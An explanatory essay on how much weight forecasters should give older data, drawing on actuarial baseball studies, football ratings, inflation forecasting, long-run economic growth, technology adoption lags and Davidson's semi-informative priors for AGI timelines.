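Insurers must decide how much weight to give each year of a customer's past claims. In *An Example of Credibility and Shifting Risk Parameters*, the actuary Mahler studied this question using the records of 16 baseball teams from 1901 to 1960. The teams formed two leagues of eight, and each team played about 150 games a year. Mahler forecast the share of games each team would lose, which averages 50% across a league because every loss is another team's win.

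The teams' quality clearly drifted. Mahler split each team's record into twelve five-year periods, and for every team the differences between periods had less than a 0.2% probability of arising by chance. The correlation between a team's results in two seasons was about 0.65 when the seasons were one year apart, 0.3 at five years and 0.1 at ten, which is about as large as luck alone could produce. (It rose again to between 0.14 and 0.28 at 16 to 20 years, which Mahler couldn't explain.)

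He then forecast each season from the plain average of a team's last few seasons, pulled towards 50% by whatever amount worked best. In the National League, the squared error was 0.0049 using one past season and 0.0053 using five. In the American League, it was 0.0056 using one and 0.0066 using five. Forecasting 50% for every team gave errors of 0.0091 in the National League and 0.0095 in the American League, and assuming that last year's result would repeat gave 0.0059 and 0.0068, respectively.

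Extra seasons therefore made the forecasts worse when they all counted equally. Mahler used the correlations between seasons to find better weights. A past season gets more weight if it correlates strongly with the season to be forecast, and less if it mostly duplicates information from other past seasons. The table gives the squared errors for both leagues together.

| Past seasons used | Equal weights | Best unequal weights | Best unequal weights, without the pull towards 50% |
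|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0052 | 0.0052 | 0.0063 |
| 2 | 0.0054 | 0.0051 | 0.0058 |
| 3 | 0.0055 | 0.0049 | 0.0054 |
| 5 | 0.0060 | 0.0048 | 0.0052 |
| 10 | 0.0070 | 0.0047 | 0.0050 |

With ten seasons of data, unequal weights cut the squared error by a third, but using only the latest season would achieve about four-fifths of that gain. Mahler saw little advantage in using more than three seasons and suggested giving 55% of the weight to the latest, 10% to each of the two before it and 25% to the league average. This forecast is typically off by about ten games in a 150-game season. Luck alone would produce an error of about six games, so no method could remove roughly a third of the remaining squared error.

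Mahler also tested exponential forgetting by updating the previous estimate with each new season. The best weight on the new season was 53% in one league and 60% in the other. When he reversed the order of the years and "forecast" earlier seasons from later ones, the best weights were 58% and 54%. A weight of 55%, for example, means a λ of 0.45 and a half-life of less than one season. A λ of 0.9 gave squared errors of 0.0061 and 0.0072, worse than the 0.0057 and 0.0061 from assuming that last year's result would repeat over the same seasons.

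Even at its best, exponential forgetting did no better than taking each team's latest season and moving it towards 50%. Its forecasts were too extreme. Teams it expected to do badly tended to do better than forecast, and teams it expected to do well tended to do worse. When Mahler chose the weights that removed this pattern, instead of those with the smallest squared error, the latest season got only 5% to 10% of the weight. That is roughly like averaging 10 to 20 years, and it made the forecasts much less accurate. Giving the league average 25% of the weight removed the pattern almost entirely and kept the errors small.

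The local-level model, in which the rate takes random steps, overstates the best weight on the newest season here. Over 150 games, luck gives a team's losing rate a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. Forecasts that repeated last year's result had errors large enough to imply that a team's true losing rate also moved by 5 or 6 points in a typical year. With those numbers, the model gives the newest season a weight of about 70%. Mahler's figure is lower because good and bad teams tended to return towards the average, while in the model every change lasts.

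### When the latest results arrive late

Insurers often have to set prices before last year's claims are complete. In Mahler's data, forecasting without the latest season increased error more than weighting the seasons badly did. Forecasting from a single season two years earlier, instead of one year earlier, raised the squared error from 0.0049 to 0.0066 in the National League and from 0.0056 to 0.0071 in the American League.

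Older seasons became more useful when the latest one was missing. Averaging three to five seasons reduced the National League error from 0.0066 to 0.0060, but barely helped in the American League. The best weight on a single season fell with its age, from about two-thirds for last year's result to 33% in one league and 25% in the other for a result from five years before. American League forecasts from ten-year-old results were hardly better than predicting 50% for every team.

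Someone forecasting five years ahead with current data is in the same position as someone forecasting next year with five-year-old data, and should also rely less on the latest season.

### Clubs and national teams

Football researchers have found fairly consistent half-lives, but their studies provide less evidence of how much discounting improves accuracy. *Ranking soccer teams on the basis of their current strength* (Ley, Van de Wiele and Van Eetvelde, 2019) compared ten models that estimate team strengths from weighted past results. The researchers tested half-lives from 30 days to two years by forecasting 3,300 English Premier League matches over ten seasons, using the previous two years of results for each forecast. The best model had a half-life of 390 days, and the best half-lives for the other nine ranged from 300 to 480 days.

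They also forecast 4,268 competitive matches between national teams from 2008 to 2017, using eight years of earlier results. The best half-life was three years for the top model and between three and four years for the rest.

The difference between clubs and countries is about what the local-level model implies, since its best half-life is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases per year. A Premier League club plays 38 league matches a year. If the 4,268 matches were spread over about 210 national teams, each played about four a year. The square root of 38/4 is about 3, so a half-life of 390 days for clubs suggests a little over three years for countries. The close agreement is partly luck, since clubs and national teams may not change at the same speed.

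Ley and colleagues don't say how accurate the forecasts were without discounting, so their results can't show how much discounting helped. They also chose each half-life on the same matches they used to score it, which makes the winning scores slightly better than they would be on new matches. Even forecasts without a half-life would have involved some discounting, because they would have excluded every club match more than two years old.

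FIFA's world ranking in 2013 is a good example of what a bad discount can do. It put half the weight on the last 12 months, a quarter on the year before, and 15% and 10% on the two years before that, so a match could lose about half its value from one month to the next. Scotland was 50th in August 2013, 63rd in September and 35th in October. The ranking by Ley and colleagues, which used a smooth three-year half-life, moved much less over the same months.

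In a 2025 preprint, Macrì-Demartino and colleagues tested whether the amount of discounting should change over time. They compared their adaptive model with two earlier models that assume a constant speed of change, using six ways of modelling goals in each of three leagues. For the second half of the 2024/25 season, the adaptive model had the best score in 10 of the 18 comparisons and tied for best in one. It was best in only one of the six Premier League comparisons. Averaged over all 18, its Brier score (an error measure, so lower is better) was only about 0.3% lower than that of either earlier model.

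The gains look larger over the last three rounds of the season, at around 3% for several models in Spain, but those scores come from only 30 matches. In Germany, the adaptive model scored worse than one of its rivals in five of the six comparisons. Every German forecast for those rounds also scored worse than assigning a one-third chance to each of a home win, a draw and an away win, which would score 0.667. All three approaches let team strengths drift, so the comparison is evidence about adjusting the discount but not about whether discounting beats treating strengths as fixed.

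### Temperature and rainfall

Weather services usually define a place's official "normal" as a 30-year average, which they update once a decade. In the 1990s, Huang and colleagues tested how well shorter averages would have predicted the same season a year later in the United States. American forecasters came to use the last 10 years for temperature and the last 15 for rainfall. The longer period for rainfall makes sense if rainfall varies more from year to year relative to its trend, because averaging out the noise then takes more years.

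If a place warms by 0.03°C a year and single seasons vary around the trend by 1°C, an average of the last 30 years will be about 0.47°C too low for next year. An average of the last 10 will be only about 0.17°C too low, though chance variation affects it more. With both sources of error included, the typical error in estimating next year's expected temperature is about 0.50°C for the 30-year average and 0.36°C for the 10-year average, so the shorter average halves the squared error. But measured against actual temperatures, which also vary by 1°C around their expected value, the squared error falls by only about 10%. A much better estimate of the underlying rate can therefore produce only a small measured improvement in real forecasts.

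### Inflation and share prices

In economics, discounting looks best in simulations. Hill and Rodrigues simulated models whose coefficients wandered randomly, jumped at fixed dates or kept returning to an average. In the basic version of each model, a λ of 0.8 cut the squared forecast error by about 60% compared with no forgetting. But they had picked 0.8 because it did best in one of these cases, and the simulated data had much less noise than most real series.

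They then forecast American inflation from 2001 to 2019 and tried five fixed values of λ from 0.9 to 1. The best value for forecasting the next quarter was 0.97, a half-life of nearly six years. That is some evidence for mild discounting, but they report errors only relative to the best λ, so the gain over no discounting could be large or tiny. For forecasts four quarters ahead, the paper gives the best value as 0.95 (a half-life of 3.4 years) in one place and 0.99 (17 years) in another.

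More elaborate forgetting methods helped when they limited the uncertainty in the model's coefficients. One such method cut the squared error for next-quarter inflation by about 12% relative to the best fixed λ. Two others discounted more steeply after a bad forecast, on the theory that a large error means the world has changed. They brought no significant gain one quarter ahead, and four quarters ahead their squared errors were 10% to 24% larger than those of the best fixed λ. Hill and Rodrigues suggest that the large errors were mostly noise. If so, the methods treated noise as change, as people do when they see change in stable sequences.

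For monthly returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, the best fixed λ for forecasting one month ahead was 1, which means no discounting. Returns are so noisy that a forecaster needs the whole record to learn from them. Pesaran and Pick found similar results for stock-index futures, where methods that favoured recent data hardly beat using the full history.

Whether discounting improves inflation forecasts depends heavily on the forecast horizon. Hassler and Pohle (2019), in *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity*, compared several methods, each using the previous 15 years of monthly data. One was exponential smoothing, with a trend added when the data seemed to call for it, and another was the plain average of all 15 years. The error of exponential smoothing divided by the error of the plain average shows how much discounting helped or hurt, and a ratio below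 1 means that it helped.

| Series | 1 month ahead | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US yearly inflation, 1948–2017 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 1.03 | 1.41 |
| US yearly inflation, 1970–2017 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| US monthly inflation | 0.63 | 0.88 | 1.07 | 0.95 |
| German yearly inflation, 1960–2017 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 1.02 | 1.55 |

The tiny figures in the first column are misleading because each month's yearly inflation figure covers eleven of the same twelve months as the previous one. The later columns are more informative. Exponential smoothing was more accurate than the plain average on every series a year ahead. Four years ahead, its squared error was 41% larger than the plain average's on the full American series and 55% larger on the German one, but it was still more accurate on the American data since 1970.

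Exponential weights may also have the wrong shape for inflation. Hassler and Pohle say inflation has long memory, meaning that the correlation between distant months fades much more slowly than exponential forgetting implies. Their preferred method starts from weights of 50% on the latest observation, then 12.5%, 6.3%, 3.9% and so on. These weights fall steeply at first and then very slowly, so observations more than ten periods old together still get 18% of the weight. Exponential weights with a λ of 0.5 also put 50% on the latest observation, but they give those older observations only 0.1%.

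On the full American series, this method's squared error was lower than exponential smoothing's by 30% for forecasts one month ahead, 13% for one year ahead and 45% for four years ahead. Some of the advantage comes from other parts of the method, which estimate a long-run mean and model short-lived patterns. Even so, a simple exponential rule can lose useful information by giving the distant past almost no weight.

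Hassler and Pohle varied the amount of data used to fit the models and found that a medium-sized window tended to work best. Inflation forecasts were much better with 120 months than with 60, while forecasts of share-price volatility barely changed once the window was longer than 250 days. A short window can make forecasts of a monthly series much worse, but 250 days of trading already contain a lot of information about volatility.

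### From frequent events to rare ones

The half-lives that did best in these studies vary widely.

| What was forecast | Observations a year | Best half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball teams' results | 150 games per team | 0.9 years |
| English club football | 38 matches per team | 1.1 years |
| National-team football | About 4 matches per team | 3 years |
| US inflation, one quarter ahead | 4 | 5.7 years |
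| S&P 500 returns, one month ahead | 12 | No discounting |

The speed of drift alone can't explain this. In *Credibility with Shifting Risk Parameters, Risk Heterogeneity, and Parameter Uncertainty*, Mahler measures drift by how long the correlation between years takes to fall by half. In the baseball data that takes about three and a half years, but the best weights fell by half in less than one year. Old seasons were still informative about a team, but 150 recent games were so much more informative that the old seasons added little.

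If teams had played fewer games, the best weights would be very different, even with the same drift. The table shows the best forecasts in that case, assuming that each team's true losing rate closes 18% of its gap to 50% every year, apart from random changes. This assumption roughly matches the correlations that Mahler found. The last column gives the reduction in squared error, measured against the true rate, compared with forecasting 50% for every team.

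| Games a season | Weight on latest season | Half-life of the weights | Weight on the league average | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50% | 0.6 seasons | 26% | 56% |
| 10 | 14% | 1.8 seasons | 56% | 26% |
| 1 | 2% | 3.1 seasons | 89% | 5% |

The top row is close to the weights that Mahler suggested, which is some reassurance that the calculation is realistic. In the bottom row, a team's own history removes only 5% of the squared error even with ideal weights, so choosing the wrong half-life could hardly matter. The forecast there depends mostly on the league average, which has nearly nine-tenths of the weight.

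Rare events are like the case in the bottom row of the table, except that the forecaster often has no comparable records to draw on. Mahler could estimate both the average and the speed of drift from 16 teams over 60 years. Someone with a single record of three events has to get both from elsewhere, for example from similar events in other places. If the rate drifts more slowly than a baseball team's quality, old cases stay useful for longer and the record is more informative than the table suggests.

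A half-life that works for frequent events shouldn't be applied to a rare event, even if the rare event's rate drifts at the same speed. With baseball's λ of 0.45 and one case a year, a single occurrence after many years without one would raise the estimate to about 55%, and five years without another would lower it to about 1%. If the true rate were 5%, both estimates would be mostly noise. It is better to use the frequent events' speed of drift to work out a half-life for the rare event.

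## Has technological change made older history a poor guide to AI?

Mahler could measure how quickly old baseball seasons lost their predictive value, but AI forecasters have no such measurement. Many still discount history steeply because they think technology now changes much faster than it did before computers.

Old cases mislead only when the frequency of the event being forecast has changed, so a changed world isn't enough to justify discounting them. Almost everything about childbirth has changed since 1800, yet about 51% of newborns are still boys, so birth registers from 1800 remain good evidence for forecasting the share of boys among next year's births. In AI, the event could be a technical breakthrough, the arrival of a product in a country's hospitals, a rise in national productivity or a new law. The frequency of each could have drifted at its own speed, or not at all.

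Whether a base rate has drifted also depends on the unit. If ten times as many people attempt something each year and each is a tenth as likely to succeed, the rate of success per year stays the same, but the rate per attempt falls by 90%.

### Twelve thousand years of growth

World output, the value of everything people produce in a year, has the longest numerical record of change. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes it as a series of growth modes, each with a constant doubling time. In the model Hanson preferred in his May 2000 revision, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and would eventually double every 6.3 years under industry. If another mode followed with a similar jump in speed, output would double about every two weeks.

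Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, replaces the separate modes with continuous acceleration. Leaving out random shocks and depreciation, his model is

growth rate = s × output^B

where s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential, and if B is positive, growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. Using data since 10,000 BCE, he estimates B at 0.55. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by about 46%, so the next doubling takes only about two-thirds as long. Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, and the model's median date for infinite output is 2047. Roodman doesn't take that literally. He thinks it means that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that output could still increase enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse.

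Growth has been slower than either model implies. Under Hanson's formula, output should have doubled in about 13 years from 2000, but by Roodman's figures it took 19. Growth has also fallen short of Roodman's predictions since 1960. When he fitted his model only to data up to 2000, the median date for infinite output was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data delayed that date by 16 years, to 2047.

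The ancient data are a separate problem. Garfinkel examined the population estimates behind economist Michael Kremer's classic 1993 paper on accelerating growth in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). As far as he could tell, the figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He concluded that growth certainly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but that a one-off transition explains the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration.

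Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disagreed in a reply to Garfinkel. He accepted that the speed-up after the year 1 could be an illusion, since an error of a factor of 1.5 in that year's population would be enough to produce it. But he thought that a series of separate growth modes needed too many parameters and fitted the better data since 1500 poorly. Roodman, who also replied, found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes and put significant weight on the episodes being over.

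Roodman gives ancient observations about a third of the weight of modern ones because they are badly measured, not because of drift. He also tried raising or lowering all the figures, the oldest by a factor of 2.7 and recent ones hardly at all, and the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. This is somewhat reassuring, but shifting all the old figures in the same direction doesn't test for an error at a single date, such as the year 1.

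This dispute makes little difference to how a forecaster should treat the last two centuries. On either account, growth was far slower in 1500 than it is today, but in the richest countries it has long been fairly steady. Roodman puts American growth in output per person at an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, and Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, describes growth per person in the leading economies as constant for 150 years. Computers arrived in the middle of this steady period. The growth record is therefore a good reason to give less weight to cases from the Middle Ages, but not to give cases from 1890 less weight than cases from 1990.

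### Shorter waits for new technologies

The clearest evidence of a speed-up is how long countries take to adopt new technologies. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country, for 15 technologies in 166 countries. Records of adoption dates are rare, so they inferred the dates from later use. Use of a technology typically grows quickly after it arrives and then more slowly, so a country where growth is still steep probably adopted it late. They estimated that the United States adopted steam and motor ships in about 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

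Technologies reached countries an average of 47 years after they were invented. This lag was 4.3 years shorter on average for technologies invented ten years later, and the trend was almost the same before and after 1950. Adoption had therefore been speeding up long before computers, which is evidence against a break in the trend when they arrived.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the method to 31 technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization's 2026 report. They found that the typical lag falls by about 1.1% with each later year of invention, which halves it every 62 years. The table compares some of their average lags with the lags implied by that trend.

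| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag | Lag on the trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 years | 73 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years | 39 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years | 38 years |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 14 years | 18 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years | 18 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 14 years |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 37 years | 14 years |
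| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 13 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years | 9 years |

Solar power and kidney transplants both date from 1954, but solar power took four times as long to arrive. That fourfold difference corresponds to about 125 years of progress on the trend line. Forecasters choosing precedents for AI should therefore consider the type of technology at least as much as its age.

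The most recent lags also look shorter than they should. The data end in 2023, so no recorded lag for 4G can exceed 14 years, even if some countries take longer. The only technologies in the study invented after 1990 are three generations of mobile network, and for these Fink and colleagues count everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. The very fast decline in lags they find after 1990, 5.7% for each later year of invention, is therefore weak evidence about technologies in general.

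Because the drift follows a trend, a forecaster can adjust old lags instead of discounting them, as actuaries do when they bring old claims up to current prices. Adjusted along the trend line to an invention from 2025, electricity's lag of 49 years becomes about 10, and solar power's lag of 56 years becomes about 25. In rich countries alone, lags decline more slowly, by 0.7% a year, so their old lags need a smaller adjustment.

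Arrival is only the start of adoption, though. *If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014) found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies but falling further behind in how widely they eventually used them. Fink and colleagues found the same divergence for inventions before 1990. They also report no trend in depth of use within rich countries. But they measure use relative to the rich countries' average, so any change those countries shared would cancel out. Their result therefore doesn't show whether American companies now put new technologies to full use faster than they did a century ago.

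### More researchers, fewer ideas from each

Adoption lags have shortened, but research has become less productive. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity as the growth that research produces divided by the number of researchers. It found that doubling the density of computer chips about every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity has halved about every 13 years.

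Yearly progress stayed fairly steady rather than speeding up, because the number of researchers kept rising while progress per researcher fell steeply. Someone who counts progress per year can therefore discount old cases only slightly, but someone who counts it per researcher has to correct for the decline.

Roodman argues that falling research productivity doesn't rule out accelerating growth. A bigger economy can support more people, more capital and better technology, which together can speed up growth even if each researcher achieves less. His estimates for the last 12,000 years show no clear long-run trend in the returns to research, though they are imprecise and depend on the same ancient data.

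In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) reported a related decline. They scored each work between −1 and 1 according to how later works cite it. A paper scores close to 1 if later works cite it without its references, presumably because it has replaced what came before, and close to −1 if they cite both. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score for papers fell by more than 90%.

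Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) replied that much of this decline comes from faulty data. A paper with no recorded references gets the maximum score, because later papers can't be counted as citing references that aren't in the database. Such gaps are more common in older records, so old papers look more disruptive than they were. Park and colleagues answered in 2025 that a significant decline remains when they exclude these papers. The size of the decline is still in dispute, and a forecaster who adjusted for the full 90% originally reported would probably be correcting partly for better record-keeping.

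Park and colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive works each year had stayed roughly stable even as the rate per paper fell, a pattern similar to the one for chips.

### Have sudden jumps become more common?

Averages can hide sudden jumps, which matter a great deal in AI forecasting. AI Impacts, a research group, searched 37 technological trends for single events that added more progress than decades at the previous rate would have. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten cases in which one event clearly added more than a century's worth of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) also lists 53 smaller or less certain jumps.

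The ten large jumps begin with the Pyramid of Djoser, built around 2650 BC, and end with a new superconductor in 1987. The other eight, including the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic and the first atomic bombs, fall between 1858 and 1958.

From 1850 to 2019 there were nine large jumps, seven before 1946 and two since. If jumps were equally likely in every year, two or fewer would fall in the later period about 17% of the time. This is very weak evidence of a slowdown and no evidence of a speed-up. The evidence for a slowdown is weaker still because four of the nine jumps were faster ways of getting messages, people or weapons across the Atlantic, so they aren't really separate cases.

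The method also makes jumps harder to find in fast-moving fields, because it measures them in years of previous progress. If a technology improves by 1% a year, a jump worth a century of progress makes it 2.7 times better. If chips double in density every two years, the same jump makes them 2⁵⁰ times denser, or about a million billion. So computing could have had many dramatic advances that didn't add to this count.

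The jumps are also not a random sample. AI Impacts (2019) began its search with about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been discontinuous, so ten jumps in 37 trends overstates how common they are. *A prior for technological discontinuities* counts big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and guesses that a closer look would confirm a third of them. That gives 4 in 50, or 8%, which its author suspects is still too high. For AI forecasting, 8% is probably a better starting point than the AI Impacts count, but it is a rate per technology, not a yearly chance.

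### Is electricity a good precedent for AI?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and electricity is one of their main precedents. Factory owners at first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and gained little. The large gains came roughly forty years after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned their factories around small motors on individual machines. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects will also depend on how fast organisations can change, which is often much more slowly than the technology improves.

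The shrinking adoption lags don't refute this, because they end when a technology arrives and most of the reorganisation comes afterwards. Computers are a closer test of whether the second delay has shortened, but the answer depends on which starting date is used. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, about 25 years after the first microprocessor and 50 years after the first electronic computers, so the delay was either much shorter than electricity's or somewhat longer.

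Critics of the electricity precedent often accept that it describes past technologies but argue that AI could break the pattern. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that people are already adopting AI faster than the precedent suggests, and that AI systems could speed up AI research inside the companies that build them without waiting for the rest of the economy to reorganise.

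Davidson gives an economic version of this argument. For most of the last 10,000 years, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. That loop weakened when people began having fewer children as they got richer. If AI could do the work of researchers, more output would pay for more AI workers, and the loop would start again. The steady growth of the last 150 years would then be a poor guide to the future. A forecaster who accepts this argument has a reason to give more weight to the much longer history of accelerating growth, unless Garfinkel's doubts about the data undermine that history.

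The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. In a joint article published in late 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several of their critics agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until systems with very general, human-level abilities existed, and that such systems would not be normal if companies built and deployed them soon. They still disagree mostly about whether and when companies will do so, and the history of electricity is little help in answering that question.

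Discounting old cases can't account for a break that hasn't happened yet. If AI will one day do most research, cases from 2015 predate that change just as cases from 1915 do, so a forecaster who keeps only recent cases still has none from after it. It is better to make separate forecasts with and without the change, then weight each by its probability. Suppose past technologies suggest a 10% chance of some economic effect within a decade. If there is a 20% chance that AI takes over most research in time to matter, and the effect would then have a 60% chance, the overall forecast is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60%, or 20%.

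Faster research also shortens only part of the process. If a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test and approve, making discovery ten times faster cuts the total from 12 years to 8.4. Most of the remaining time goes to trials and regulatory review, and older cases may still be good evidence of how long those take unless AI speeds them up too.

### A separate discount for each question

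How quickly regulation follows an invention is the hardest of these questions to measure, and there is no obvious trend. The United States passed its first federal law on aviation safety in 1926, 23 years after the first powered flight. It set national safety standards for cars in 1966, about 80 years after their invention. Congress put atomic energy under civilian control within a year of Hiroshima. Three hand-picked cases are weak evidence, but how dangerous a technology seemed probably affected the delay more than when it was invented.

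The evidence supports different treatment for each kind of forecast.

| What is being forecast | How the frequency seems to have moved | What to do with cases from before computers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly progress in leading economies | Roughly steady since the nineteenth century | Keep them, with little discount |
| Progress per researcher | Halved about every 13 years | Correct for the trend |
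| Large jumps in a technology | No clear change, from a biased sample | Keep them, but lower the rate to allow for selection |
| Arrival of a technology in a country | Lags halved about every 62 years | Correct for the trend and match the type of technology |
| Time from arrival to economic effect | Unclear, since the comparison depends on the starting date | Keep them and use a wide range |
| Time until regulation | No clear change | Keep them and match the level of danger |

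A single discount for all old history would get most of these wrong. For example, a forecaster who used the 13-year halving of research productivity as a half-life for everything would give the 1926 aviation law about 0.5% of the weight of a law passed in 2026. That would be reasonable only if governments' responses to new technology had changed just as quickly, and there is little evidence that they have.

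## How should years before computers count in a forecast of AGI?

Nobody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), so its record consists entirely of failures, and a forecast depends on which of them count. Davidson worked through this problem in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and for no more money. His central estimate was an 8% chance that someone would build it by the end of 2036, and other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

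Davidson deliberately left out what AI systems could already do. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began at a conference at Dartmouth College. Since then, this person has learned only how much effort has gone into AI and that AGI hasn't arrived.

### Four inputs

The method generalises Laplace's rule and needs four inputs:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success at the first attempt, before there are any failures to learn from.
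- The number of virtual successes sets how firmly the forecaster holds that opinion. The more there are, the less each failure changes the forecast.
- The regime start time is the date from which failures count as evidence.
- The trial definition is what counts as one attempt, such as a calendar year.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures

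chance of success in the next trial = 1/(N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. With one trial a year from 1956, it implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, which Davidson considers far too high for such an ambitious project. With one trial a month, the ten-year figure would be 99%. He avoids this sensitivity to trial length by choosing the first-trial probability and the trial definition together, so that the chance of success in, for example, the first 20 years is the same whether a trial lasts a month or a year.

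Failures lower the forecast because they are more likely if AGI is hard to build. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100. With one virtual success, the yearly chance falls to 1/150 after 50 failures and 1/200 after 100. After 100 failures, it would be 1/110 with ten virtual successes and 1/1,100 with a tenth of one. Davidson finds the update with one virtual success the most reasonable and mostly uses that value. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/N and n failures so far, the chance of AGI within the next m trials is m/(N + n + m − 1). There were 64 failures from 1956 to the end of 2020, and 16 years remained until the end of 2036, so a first-trial probability of 1/100 gives 16/179, or 8.9%.

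The first-trial probability matters most and is the hardest input to pin down. Davidson listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, with a median time of 75 years. Because that list leaves out fields that failed, he drew a cautious estimate of 1/300 from it. Famous mathematical conjectures have about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in a given year, though he doubts that they resemble AGI much. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 and a best guess of about 1/300, while calling all the arguments for it fairly weak. With a 1956 start, this range gives forecasts from 1.5% to 8.9%, and 1/300 gives 4.2%. (Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to the report, gives his first-trial probability as 4%, but that is roughly the forecast for 2036.)

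### Seven thousand years of failures

Davidson rejects giving every year since 5000 BC equal weight, because technology now advances much faster than it did in ancient times. Epoch AI makes the same objection, since equal weights imply that AGI was as likely in any ancient year as it is today. One could argue for starting the count in 5000 BC because people have been trying to automate their work since society began. Weighting all those years equally lowers the forecast for 2036 from 8.9% to 0.22%.

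Davidson tried three ways of giving early years less weight. He weighted each year by world population, by the percentage growth of the world economy, or by the percentage growth of French income per person. He chose France because it has long records and was near the technological frontier in both Roman and modern times. In each case he scaled the weights so that an average year between 1956 and 2020 counted as one trial. The years from 5000 BC to 1956 then count as 168 trials when weighted by population, 220 by world economic growth, and 139 by French income growth.

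| Start of the count | Failures by the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036 if the first-trial probability is 1/100 | If it is 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 20 | 12% | 4.8% |
| 1956 | 64 | 8.9% | 4.2% |
| 1650, equal years | 370 | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| 5000 BC, weighted by French income growth | 203 | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| 5000 BC, weighted by population | 232 | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| 5000 BC, weighted by economic growth | 284 | 4.0% | 2.7% |
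| 5000 BC, equal years | About 7,000 | 0.22% | 0.22% |

The three weightings give fairly similar results, and they reduce the 1956 forecast by at most about half. Exponential forgetting with a half-life of about 95 to 150 years would leave the same total weight on the years before 1956.

In the formula, earlier failures have the same effect as a lower first-trial probability. Someone who starts at 1/100 in 5000 BC and counts 139 weighted failures before 1956 has a probability of 1/239 for that year. From then on, their forecasts match those of someone who ignores everything before 1956 and starts at 1/239. With the other two weightings, the equivalent starting probabilities are 1/268 and 1/320. Forecasters already disagree about the first-trial probability by more than that, so including the weighted years before 1956 adds little to the uncertainty.

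Only weighting all years equally changes the forecast dramatically, and the absence of AGI so far is evidence against doing so. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 and equally weighted years from 5000 BC, the chance of reaching the end of 2020 without AGI was 1.4%, compared with 61% for a 1956 start. A forecaster who had thought the two starts equally plausible should therefore now favour 1956 by more than 40 to 1. Assuming a far lower first-trial probability would make the early start more plausible, but then the low forecast would come mostly from that assumption.

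Another, simpler reason to give the early years almost no weight is that a failure is evidence about how hard something is only if success was possible. Suppose one person thinks AGI takes a few decades of work with computers and another thinks it takes a thousand years. Both would have been sure that nobody would build it in 1700, so its absence then favours neither view. Weighting by population or economic growth makes early failures count less, but it still assumes that progress in farming and metalwork gave people some chance of producing AGI.

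The same argument could justify ignoring some of the years after 1956. Davidson considers starting the count in 2000, roughly when, by one estimate, a billion dollars could first buy about as much computing power as a human brain has. If AGI needs that much power, failures in the 1960s are nearly as uninformative as failures in 1700. But the start date matters much less if the forecaster already expected AGI to be hard. Moving it from 1956 to 2000 raises the forecast by about three percentage points at a first-trial probability of 1/100, but by only 0.6 points at 1/300.

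### The distant past as a source of successes

Forecasters can also use early history to estimate how often very large changes happen. One of Davidson's reference classes is technological developments that transformed work and society. He assumes that there have been two, presumably the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. From this he concludes that the first-trial probability should be below 1/130, because AGI in particular is less likely than a transformative development of any kind. He finds this only somewhat informative, since perhaps no past development has had an impact comparable to AGI's.

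The weighting also affects this estimate a great deal. Two events in 12,000 equally weighted years would give a rate of one per 6,000 years. If the 1/130 is simply two events divided by the number of trials, those 12,000 years count as only about 260 modern years.

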